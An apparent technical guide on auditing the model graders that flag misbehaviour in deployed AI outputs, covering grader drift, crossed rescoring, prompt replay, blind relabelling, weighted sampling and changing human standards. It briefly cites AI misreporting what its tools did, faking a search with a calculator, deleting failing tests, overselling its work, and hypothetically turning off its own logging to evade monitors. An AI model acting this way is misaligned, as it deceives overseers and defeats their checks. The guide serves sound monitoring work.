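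Both datasets contain ordinary quality ratings, and Li didn't test rare flags or long agent transcripts. The anchor alarm also pools all topics, so a grader that changed only on code would move the average very little. If code made up a tenth of the anchors, a shift of 0.25 on code would move the overall average by 0.025.

### What the human labels add

The labels aren't needed to detect a change in the average gap, because they cancel, as the human scores did when the school compared two grader versions:

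average (new score − label) − average (old score − label) = average new score − average old score

Li's gap statistic only halves this difference, so frozen outputs and the old grader's stored scores are enough.

The grader's own stored scores are probably a better reference than human scores for detecting grader changes. A grader's scores may differ a lot from human scores on one anchor and not at all on the next, which adds noise when the monitor draws anchors at random. If the grader hasn't changed, its new scores should differ much less from its stored ones. The number of rescorings needed grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise would cut that number to about a quarter.

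Comparing scores anchor by anchor also reveals changes that barely affect the average. When Flash replaced Pro on HelpSteer2, the average correctness score moved by only −0.008, but the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the responses. Such a change could be serious for a monitor that flags outputs. Suppose the anchor set has 100 bad outputs and 100 clean ones. The old grader flags 90 of the bad outputs and one of the clean ones, while the new grader flags 80 and 11. Both flag 91 anchors, so the average gap is identical. But on live traffic with a true rate of 1%, the flag rate would rise from 1.9% to 11.7%. Comparing the two graders' verdicts on each anchor would reveal at least 20 changes, without needing any labels.

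The company needs labels to find out which version is closer to the human standard. In this example, they show that J has fallen from 0.89 to 0.69, so the company should keep the old grader if it can. If the new grader had instead kept all the old flags and also flagged the ten bad anchors that the old one missed, J would have risen to 0.99. Fiedler notes that LangChain and Microsoft already recommend rerunning the same human-labelled set whenever the grader changes. This works as long as the labels still reflect the current standard.

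Other label-free tests check for changes in the hosted model. *You've Changed* (2025) describes collecting text from a fixed set of prompts at different times and using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to decide whether the texts came from the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test meant to answer the same question with as few queries as possible. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to track hosted models can detect a single step of fine-tuning. These tests cost little to run and can be more sensitive than anchors, but they may raise an alarm over a change that affects no flags. They would also miss an edit to the company's own parser or threshold, which anchors can catch because they go through the whole grading pipeline.

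### Anchor-set size and rescoring frequency

In Li's table, the number of anchors and the rescoring frequency increase together, so the table doesn't show how much each one helps. Another experiment kept 200 anchors and varied only the frequency. With the stricter prompt on TL;DR, the median delay was 640 outputs with one rescoring per 20 outputs, 330 with one per 10 and 202 with one per five. Each delay equals 32 to 40 rescorings, so rescoring twice as often roughly halves the delay.

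Li also argues that a larger set triggers the alarm sooner because it supplies more evidence per output. That seems wrong, since the monitor rescores one anchor per five outputs whether the set holds 50 or 200. A larger set helps because it is more likely to include the kinds of output on which the grader has changed.

For a rare behavior, this matters more than how often the anchors are rescored. Suppose an update makes the grader wrongly flag an extra 1% of clean outputs, which would double the false-alarm rate of the grader in the earlier examples. If a set of clean anchors contains no outputs of the newly flagged kind, rescoring it will never reveal the change. The next table shows the chance of this happening.

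| Clean anchors | Chance that none is affected |
|---|---|
| 12 | 89% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A monitor for rare behavior therefore needs several hundred clean anchors, plus enough bad ones to check sensitivity. The clean anchors can be unlabelled outputs from live traffic, because nearly all of it is clean and people need to read only the outputs whose verdicts change. With 200 clean anchors, two verdicts would change on average, and the company could score those two outputs several more times to rule out randomness.

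Much smaller sets can detect large shifts in quality scores. Zhang and Yang found about 24 anchors sufficient for working graders, and for the Qwen and Gemma upgrades, sets of that size gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. Choosing anchors at random, without fixing the shares of clean and flawed examples, worked badly in very small sets, and 62% of random draws of eight couldn't be used to compare clean with flawed proposals. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the disagreement was close to the limit that calls for calibration, even larger subsets agreed with the full set only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend using a larger pool for such close cases.

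How often to rescore the anchors depends on how long the company can tolerate an undetected grader change. Li ties rescoring to the number of live outputs, but a service with 100,000 transcripts a week would then rescore 20,000 anchors a week, far more than the roughly 100 needed to detect the Flash swap. Rescoring the whole set of 200 every night would probably have revealed that swap within a day or two, and would take 1,400 grader calls a week. When the company plans the upgrade itself, it can compare the two grader versions before deployment and doesn't need a sequential test.

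## Audit designs that trace a change to its source

An anchor set can show that the grader has changed, but not how much of a rise in live flags the change explains. To find that out, a company needs an audit whose comparisons each vary only one thing. It can have the old and new graders score the same outputs, run the old and new models on the same prompts, and have the same people label outputs from both periods.

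Suppose a company upgraded its grader and released a new model in June. The flag rate was 1.89% in May and 2.88% in July, a rise of 0.99 percentage points.

### Crossed rescoring

In crossed rescoring, each grader scores the outputs from both months.

| | May's outputs | July's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 1.89% | 2.30% |
| New grader | 2.40% | 2.88% |

The company's chart contained only the 1.89% and the 2.88%. The other two cells show what would have happened if only one thing had changed. On May's outputs, the new grader flags 0.51 points more than the old one. With the old grader, July's outputs draw 0.41 points more flags than May's. These two effects add up to 0.92 points, and the remaining 0.07 is their interaction:

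interaction = 2.88 − 2.40 − 2.30 + 1.89 = 0.07

The interaction arises because the new grader adds 0.51 percentage points to the flag rate on May's outputs but 0.58 on July's. That could happen if the new grader is stricter about long answers and July has more of them. The sign of the interaction also depends on whether changes are measured in points or ratios. The new grader's flag rate on May's outputs is 27% higher than the old grader's, and the old grader's rate is 22% higher on July's outputs than on May's. Multiplying these increases predicts a rate of 2.92% for the new grader on July's outputs. The actual rate is 2.88%, so the interaction is positive in points but negative in ratios.

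With 10,000 outputs from each month, the 0.41-point difference has a standard error of about 0.20 points. The 0.51-point difference between the graders on the same outputs has a standard error of about 0.10 if the graders disagree on 91 of those outputs. The interaction of 0.07 points would have a standard error of around 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

The company should also rerun the old grader on May's outputs instead of relying on the stored flags. If the rate is no longer near 1.89%, the "old" grader is not the one that ran in May. Several runs per output would reduce the noise in this check, though *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but not more accurate.

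### How the order changes the split

A company that wants to divide the whole 0.99 points between the grader and the outputs has to assign the interaction to one of them or split it. If it changes one thing at a time, the order of the changes determines which one gets the interaction.

| Order | Grader | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Grader first, then outputs | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Outputs first, then grader | 0.58 | 0.41 |
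| Average of the two | 0.545 | 0.445 |

The average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied it to prediction models that do worse in a new setting. Here the players are the parts of the data that may have changed, such as patients' ages or the relation between age and vital signs. They estimate the model's performance with every combination of changed and unchanged parts, then average each part's contribution over all orders in which the parts could change. The shares always sum to the total change in performance, and a part that hasn't changed gets a share of zero.

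In one test, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care was trained on data from Midwestern hospitals, with many older patients removed, and then applied to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. Adding older patients to the training data and retraining closed 36.6% of the gap, which is reasonably close to that estimate.

Nobody can observe a hospital with the South's ages and the Midwest's illnesses, so the method estimates such combinations by reweighting real patients. This requires that whatever occurs in the new data also occurs in the old, and that the researchers know which variables cause which. In an example from Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the same loss of performance has two different correct explanations, depending on the direction of causation. Auditing a grader is easier because the company can run the missing combinations instead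 of estimating them.

Shapley averaging gives a fair summary, but the average is not the effect of any change a team could actually make. Going back to the old grader in July would lower the flag rate from 2.88% to 2.30%, a drop of 0.58 points rather than the Shapley average of 0.545. Going back to May's outputs would lower it by 0.48 points. These drops add up to more than the whole rise because each includes the interaction between grader and outputs. It is better to publish all four rates and use the average only where a single split is unavoidable.

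### Replaying old prompts with the new model

The 0.41 points for the outputs still combine the effects of the new model and the new traffic. To separate them, the company runs May's prompts through the new model and has the old grader score the replies. If the grader flags 2.17% of them, the new model accounts for 0.28 points and the change from May's prompts to July's accounts for the other 0.13. The split again depends on the order of the changes. Running the old model on July's prompts would instead measure the traffic effect under the old model, and a full Shapley split between grader, model and traffic needs all eight combinations of old and new.

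*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports the largest published test of replay, covering four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations. The team drew user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the model's release, the same graders checked real traffic so the team could compare the forecast with the outcome.

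The forecasts were good at ranking behaviors by frequency. Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least that factor. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

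Replay was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. The team registered these forecasts before the release and later revised them when it improved the pipeline, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

Replay can support a diagnosis or distort it, as two behaviors show. In production, GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 207. When GPT-5.4 was replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, the rate was 198, so new traffic explains little of the rise. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, rose from 11 to 35 per 100,000 in production, but GPT-5.4's rate in the replay was only 1.7. Taken literally, these figures would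 mean that the new model had nearly stopped the behavior on the old traffic and that changes in how people used it raised the rate about twentyfold.

Williams and colleagues attribute that miss mainly to differences between the replay environment and production. They measured this using GPT-5.4's replay of its own production traffic, in which only the environment differed. They estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

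An audit should therefore rerun May's prompts through both the old and new models, with the same tools and settings, and take the difference between the results. Faults in the environment cancel if they affect both models equally. This matters even when the environment is fairly good, because the new model in the example raises the flag rate by only 15%, far less than a typical forecast error of 1.5 times. But if the new model relies more on a badly simulated tool, that tool's faults won't cancel.

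The choice of weeks also matters. The median behavior varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one release to the next, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during that time. Prompts from the weeks just before a release are probably the best match for what follows.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, networks and earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When the simulator had no extra help, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only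 network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

### What a good forecast says about the grader

OpenAI's study handles grader error by freezing the graders. Williams and colleagues write that their rates are the outputs of fixed procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect". Freezing the graders is enough to prevent a grader update from being mistaken for a change in the model. They also used recomputed GPT-5 scores on the older tests because the graders had changed since GPT-5's system card.

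But the forecasts predict only a flag rate. If half the flags were false alarms in both replay and production, a forecast could match the production flag rate perfectly and the true rate would still be half as high. If a new model changed the graders' error rate, for example by writing longer answers, the change would appear in both the forecast and the outcome. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that replay reproduces what the graders will flag, but it provides no evidence about how often the graders are right.

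### Labelling both periods blind

In the worked case, the new model's 0.28 points could likewise be more misbehavior or more false alarms. To find out, the company takes a sample of May's outputs, a sample of the replayed ones and a sample of July's. It shuffles them, removes dates and model names, and gives them all to the same reviewers. Suppose their labels give these rates, with the old grader's sensitivity at 90% throughout:

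| Outputs | True rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate, old grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, May's prompts | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.89% |
| New model, May's prompts | 1.20% | 1.10% | 2.17% |
| New model, July's prompts | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.30% |

Multiplying the rise in the true rate by Youden's J gives the part of each step that comes from behavior. For the new model, that is 0.20 × 0.89, or 0.18 points. The other 0.10 points are extra false alarms. Repeating the calculation for the traffic completes the audit.

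| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| New grader version, on May's outputs | 0.51 |
| Interaction of grader and outputs | 0.07 |
| New model: more misbehavior | 0.18 |
| New model: more false alarms | 0.10 |
| New traffic: more misbehavior | 0.04 |
| New traffic: more false alarms | 0.09 |

Only 0.22 of the 0.99 points reflect more misbehavior. Users encounter a quarter more misbehavior than in May, which is worth investigating, but the chart showed a 52% rise.

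Medical researchers use blind relabelling when they compare patients from different studies. *Spinal radiographic progression over 2 years in ankylosing spondylitis patients* compares people on a newer drug with a historical group. The study pooled the X-rays from both groups, and two trained readers rescored them all without knowing each image's group or date. A third reader decided the 10% of cases on which the two differed most.

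*Impact of Dose Tapering of Tumor Necrosis Factor Inhibitor on Radiographic Progression* did not hide the order of the X-rays from readers, because knowing it makes them more sensitive to change. This makes sense when a reader is looking for slight growth between two images of the same spine. Outputs from May and July come from different conversations, so the date would give reviewers little except an expectation about what they will find. For replayed prompts, reviewers can get some of the benefits of both designs by reading the two models' answers side by side without knowing which is newer.

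Blinding is also harder with text than with X-rays. A reviewer may recognize the new model from an output's layout or from an event the output mentions. The company can ask reviewers to guess each output's period. If they guess much better than chance, the company should distrust a small difference between the periods.

### When the company cannot rerun anything

If the old model is gone and its prompts were never stored, a company can't run the missing combinations and may have only labelled outputs from two periods. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for such data. It first splits a change in average error into a part from a changed mix of inputs and a part from different outcomes on the same inputs, then searches for subgroups where either part is large. The user has to set the minimum subgroup size and the smallest change of interest in advance, which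 limits the temptation to explain noise.

Any of these audits can benefit from looking within subgroups. In a simulation by Li, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, even when a strong grader scored 30% of the outputs. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop with the same amount of grading.

Methods that use no current labels are less reliable. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that two sources of change can occur together, and that a test representing only one of them can misjudge current performance. The prediction-powered risk monitor of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by using a few fresh labels at every step. In one experiment, they added increasing noise to a classifier's input images, and the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600.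 Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

Such a monitor is a good trigger for an audit. The fresh labels correct for changes in the grader, provided the same grader version scores the labelled and unlabelled outputs within each step. A worse grader may then delay an alarm, but it doesn't make false alarms more likely than the design allows. An alarm still doesn't identify the cause, because the monitor's measure of average error rises in the same way whether the model or the traffic has changed.

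### Sampling for rare behavior

The worked case assumed that the labels were precise. With plain random samples, detecting a rise from 1.00% to 1.25% at two standard errors would take about 14,000 labels from each period. Most of those labels would go to obviously clean outputs.

The company can do much better by sampling outputs with unequal probabilities. It labels a large share of the flagged outputs, a smaller share of those that scored just below the threshold, and a small share of the rest. To correct for the unequal sampling, it weights each bad output it finds by one divided by the probability of drawing it. The table shows this method applied to 100,000 of May's outputs, assuming that most of the grader's misses have fairly high scores.

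| Group | Outputs | Bad | Labels | Weight per label | Bad ones found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,890 | 900 | 1,000 | 1.89 | 476 |
| Passed, high score | 5,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 5 | 16 |
| Passed, low score | 93,110 | 20 | 1,000 | 93 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the last column by the weights gives 900 + 80 + 20, or 1,000 bad outputs, which is the correct 1%. The standard error is about 0.06 points, compared with 0.18 for 3,000 random labels. With 3,000 labels sampled this way in each period, the rise of 0.25 points would be almost three standard errors of the difference. The traffic's contribution to the rise, 0.05 points, would still be too small to detect.

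Skipping the low-scoring group would save a third of the labels and lose almost nothing in May, but it would miss any misbehavior by the new model that the grader scores as harmless. Even 1,000 labels from this group give weak protection, because finding no bad outputs among them shows only, with 95% confidence, that the group contains fewer than about 280. Each bad output found in the sample adds 0.09 points to the estimate.

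Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report. They want the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from another model:

sampling weight = views × (risk score + small constant)

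The constant gives every item some chance of selection. The risk score never serves as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation that made the risk score much worse at finding violations, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but its interval widened by 63%.

In production, this sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In the simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the interval by 46%, and weighting by its square narrowed it by a further 15% or so. But weighting by the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score did, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled carried enormous weights.

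The design removes the sampling problem but not labelling errors, because a language model does most of Pinterest's labelling. False alarms can make up much of the count when violations are rare, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect. The model scores the same items again, and experts review the detections that most influence the estimate. Rescoring can reveal randomness or a change in the model, but only the expert review can catch a mistake the model makes every time.

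This check would not help if violations and the model's misses both rose while the measured rate stayed flat. To catch that, Pinterest also has people review a random part of each day's sample, including items the model has passed. The team draws this part with the same probabilities as the main sample, because error rates from a convenient set of examples could be wrong for the content users see. It also found that labelling decisions and changes of topic often move the daily rate more than sampling error does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce their effect.

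Another way to save labels is to decide which output to label next as the labels arrive. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests such a method on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation. The method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with 742 for the best rival, a modest saving on a very common category. Li also cites a proof that, for prediction-powered estimates like these, choosing the outputs with the most uncertain scores is no better in the long run than sampling at a fixed rate.

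For extremely rare behavior, even generating enough replies takes a lot of compute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that an event that occurs once in 100,000 requires around a million samples. It proposes using more of the compute on partly written replies that seem to be heading toward the event. A replay could use this method to compare two models on a behavior that neither shows in an ordinary sample, but the result would still depend on a grader recognizing the behavior.

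### From an observed pattern to a likely source

The table assumes that sampling error is small enough for each pattern to be real.

| Observed pattern | Likely source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor scores move without a planned upgrade | A silent change to the grader | Stop comparing with earlier flag rates and rescore old outputs |
| The new grader flags more of the old outputs; the old grader's rate on new outputs is unchanged | New grader version | Label the outputs on which the graders disagree |
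| The new grader is stricter only on new outputs | Interaction: the grader reacts to something new in them | Split the outputs by length, topic and layout |
| The old grader flags more new outputs, but both models have the same rate on old prompts | Traffic drift | Compare the mix of traffic, then label within strata |
| The new model has more flags on old prompts, and blind labels confirm more bad outputs | Model drift | Consider a fix or a rollback |
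| The new model has more flags on old prompts, but blind labels show the same true rate | Error shift from the new model's style or length | Recalibrate the grader |
| The flag rate is flat, but reviewers find more bad outputs among those the grader passed | More misbehavior and lower sensitivity | Revise the grader and estimate the true rate from labels |
| Replaying the old model doesn't reproduce its old production rate | Faulty replay environment | Repair it before blaming the model or the users |
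| Reviewers judge old outputs differently from the first time | Changed human standard | Relabel both periods under one standard |

Several rows can apply at once, as they did in the worked case.

### What a company cannot recover later

Each comparison needs something that the company may have deleted. If it kept May's outputs and flags but lost the old grader, it can have the new grader score May's outputs. That gives it every rate in the first table except the 2.30%. It can then split the rise into 0.51 points for the grader and 0.48 for the outputs, but it can't tell how much of the 0.48 is interaction. If it kept the old grader but lost May's outputs, it lacks the 2.40% instead, and the split becomes 0.58 for the grader and 0.41 for the outputs.

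Reviewers also cannot relabel May's outputs once they are lost. Any labels from that time are still usable only if the reviewers' standard has not changed, and nobody can check that on the original outputs.

Without the old prompts, the company can't replay May's traffic, but it can still run the old model on July's prompts if that model is available. Otherwise, it may have to use prompts from another source. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion study, OpenAI found that 95% of such predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common behaviors from rare ones, but not to explain a 50% rise.

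Simulating an agent's session takes more than the prompt, and OpenAI could do it only for coding sessions where it had the complete state of the code. A sample drawn with unequal probabilities can't be used to estimate rates if the company loses those probabilities, because they are needed to calculate the weights. Pinterest stores the probabilities with each day's sample, along with the labels and the versions of the model, prompt and policy.

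A company could avoid these losses by keeping a random sample of 10,000 conversations a month, with their system prompts and tool results. The sample would support all the comparisons above, though it would give only rough answers for rare behavior. Where privacy rules require deletion after a few weeks, the company has to do the crossed rescoring and the replay before the deadline. After that, if the old grader is gone too, the company has only the two rates, 1.89% and 2.88%, and can't tell how much of the rise came from the grader and how much from the model.

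## When the human standard itself changes

Grader corrections, blind relabelling and labelled anchor sets all use people's judgments as a fixed standard, but those judgments can change too. Reviewers may apply the same rubric more strictly than a few months ago, or the company may rewrite the rubric. The monitored model may also start doing something the rubric doesn't cover, in which case both the grader and the reviewers will probably pass it.

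### One rubric, different raters

A change of reviewers can hide a real trend in scores. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a deployed AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026 on nine aspects, such as latency and conversation structure. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second, stricter reviewer joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the batches they shared, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations (SD) lower than the first's. The raw scores stayed flat, but the scores adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.53 SD.

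A single offset would not have fixed this, because the newcomer was 1.40 SD harsher on latency but only 0.13 SD harsher on conversation structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. The two reviewers agreed on whether the video froze, but not on how long a pause is too long. Labels in behavioral monitoring are probably also steadier for "deleted a failing test" than for "gave too favorable an impression".

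Educational testing has a standard remedy, a statistical model with a separate term for each rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one called the many-facet Rasch model:

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − rater's threshold for k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives, say, a 5 instead of a 4. A severe rater lowers those odds for every output, and the thresholds capture habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The method requires overlap between raters, because if one group read only January's outputs and another only July's, harsher raters and worse outputs would explain a drop in scores equally well.

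Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model on 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources. By raw average, T5 was the best AI system. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including the summaries written by people. The new ranking is not very secure. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, without changing the ranking much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a joint version, so the results may not share a scale. They call their results a proof of concept.

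This kind of model usually gives each rater one fixed severity, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters can change during an assessment. The gap between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across nine batches, more than chance would explain. The improvement remained when Zhang and Esposito used only the scores of the reviewer who had been present throughout. But if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the data would look the same as if the agent had improved. To rule that out, the reviewers would have to rescore some old interviews.

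### The same raters at different times

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among a set of AI-generated ideas. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that people are inconsistent. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the interval, from −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero, so the evidence that people drifted in one direction is weak despite the paper's title.

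Correcting for the repeated idea still changed the study's conclusion. A second set of AI ideas, chosen to suit the first round of ratings, scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Subtracting each person's change in rating on the repeated idea reduced that gain to −0.16. The correction is also noisy because each person had only one repeated idea, and its interval (−0.77 to 0.45) includes the original gain.

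A small set of repeated items can miss a large change in the human standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, although the passages came in random order. This annotator also unknowingly judged 80 passages twice, and only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. Even a real rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels out of 80. If a behavior has a true rate of 1%, doubling the rate at which it is marked would change less than one label on average, so the repeated items should include many borderline outputs.

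Reviewers' standards also depend on what else they are reviewing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When one image in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous images, and a majority vote of seven students did worse. The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous images at 20% among the unlabelled images, but raised it from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback. This change alone reduced misses and increased false alarms.

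Trained transcript reviewers may be less susceptible, but the effect could still distort an audit. In the unequal-probability sample described in the previous section, about 16% of the outputs that people read were bad, compared with 1% in a random sample of the same traffic. If a company used one design in May and the other in July, its reviewers might miss more cases in July for that reason alone. The company should keep the share of bad outputs similar in both periods.

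Statistical corrections don't fix these misses, because they adjust the grader toward the human labels. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) makes the same point about studies that use noisy human codings of television advertisements to validate a language model. Epping and colleagues had some success asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then recalibrating both individual and group answers on images with known labels. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes-or-no labels.

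### Criteria that change during reading

In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues named the way people discover and revise their criteria while reading a model's outputs "criteria drift". Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw this again in *Who's Keeping Score?*, where they watched 12 practitioners who use model graders in their jobs refine the scoring of résumés, essays and other records. The participants found criteria as they went along, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. The sessions were short, so they show that people revise their criteria but not how much this changes a measured rate.

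Such revisions can easily enter a dataset. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled a random set of social media posts and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 of these by discussion, refining the guidelines in the process, and used the refined version on the remaining sets. This is reasonable when building a benchmark. But if the sets had been successive months of traffic, the guideline change could have caused some of the difference between months.

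### A rewritten rubric

A planned change is easier to measure. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ties every label to a fixed version of the content policy. When the policy changes, experts relabel a reference set under the new version. Each item then has an old and a new label, so the team can count how many items moved in each direction before it changes any grader.

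If the experts have become stricter since they made the old labels, their stricter judgment will look like part of the policy change in this comparison. To separate the two, they could relabel a sample under both versions of the policy. Suppose they originally labeled 300 of 1,000 items bad, and now label 320 bad under the old policy and 380 under the new one. The experts' own drift accounts for 20 of the additional items and the new policy for 60. This method depends on people being able to switch between rules, which is hard. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that people misjudge images when a small clause in the policy changes the right answer.

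*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling everything is often impractical. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a less laborious method. Moderators use keywords and text similarity to find the cases that a new policy probably affects, and relabel only those. The search will miss some affected cases, so moderators should also check a random sample of the rest.

A new rubric usually means a new grader version, so the company has to measure the grader's error rates again, even if the edit seems minor. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking rubric edits can preserve a model judge's performance on a benchmark while lowering its accuracy on the intended material by up to 27.9%.

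### Behavior outside the rubric

Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that their results don't capture types of failure missing from their rubric. The same can happen in monitoring. Suppose the rubric for monitor evasion covers only tests and reviews, and an agent starts turning off its own logging. The flag rate, the precision and the reviewers' labels could all stay the same.

To find such behavior, people have to read some outputs without the rubric and note anything that looks wrong. This takes a lot of reading, because if a behavior occurs in one output per thousand, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including it. Pinterest looks for novelty more directly. It trains a model to estimate how likely each item is to belong to the existing reference set, then sends the least likely items to experts. This should find unusual content, but it could miss a new behavior that resembles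 ordinary work.

When the company adds the behavior to its rubric, it should also check old outputs for that behavior. Otherwise, the behavior will seem to have begun when reviewers started looking for it.

### Renewing an anchor set

An anchor set also becomes outdated. It lacks new products and behaviors, and engineers may have tuned the grader's prompt on it. If the company simply replaces the set, the average gap between grader and human scores will probably change abruptly, because the new outputs are easier or harder to grade.

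The company can avoid this by running both sets for a while. The same grader version scores both, so any difference in the average gap comes from the outputs and their labels. The new set then gets its own baseline. Current reviewers label the new outputs and a random sample of the old ones in one shuffled batch, using the old rubric and without seeing the earlier labels. If the rubric has changed, they also label both groups under the new one. The company should store each label with its date, reviewer and rubric version, and keep the old outputs even after it stops scoring them regularly.

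Each new set also restarts any sequential test for grader changes. With Li's limit of 10% per set, the chance of at least one false alarm across five sets could be as high as 50%. Raising the alarm threshold from 100 to 500 would bring that maximum back to 10%, but real changes would take longer to detect.

### How linking errors add up

Suppose reviewers relabel 400 old outputs at each renewal, and 8% of the labels change. The estimated shift in the share of outputs they call bad has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the company links each set only to the one before it, these errors accumulate, as they do over repeated grader upgrades. The total random error grows with the square root of the number of links, but a bias that is the same at every link grows in proportion to the number of links. This could happen if reviewers recognize old outputs and repeat their earlier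 labels. The table assumes a renewal every quarter and a bias of half a point per link.

| Time | Links | Random error (points) | Accumulated bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 years | 16 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

These points are measured on the relabelled outputs, which would include many borderline cases, so the effect on live traffic would differ. Relabelling four times as many outputs would halve the random error but leave the bias unchanged.

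Testing programs have the same problem. Hongwen Guo showed in 2010 that errors from repeatedly linking test forms can become large enough to matter compared with a score's ordinary measurement error, and gave a formula for tracking them. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* examines 44 administrations of the SAT, a US college admissions test, and finds that score conversions drifted more slowly when each form had several links instead of one.

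A company can likewise link each new set to the original one as well as to its predecessor. The direct link has an error of only 1.4 points even after four years, though by then the original outputs may look little like current traffic. The company can also compare the two routes to check for errors. Battauz (2022) explains in *Testing for differences in chain equating* that different routes between the same two tests can give different conversions because of chance or systematic error. Suppose that after a year the chain of four links suggests that reviewers have become eight points stricter, while the direct link suggests one point. The seven-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so the company should look for a bias in its links.

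### Today's standard or the standard of the time

After a rubric changes, the company has to decide which version to apply to old outputs. Suppose that in January, the company counted both false claims and failures to mention a known bug as overselling. By July, it has moved the omissions to a separate category. Out of 10,000 outputs each month, those with false claims rise from 60 to 90, and those with only an omission fall from 140 to 60.

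| Rubric | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July's rubric for both months | 0.6% | 0.9% | Up 50% |
| Each month's own rubric | 2.0% | 0.9% | Down 55% |
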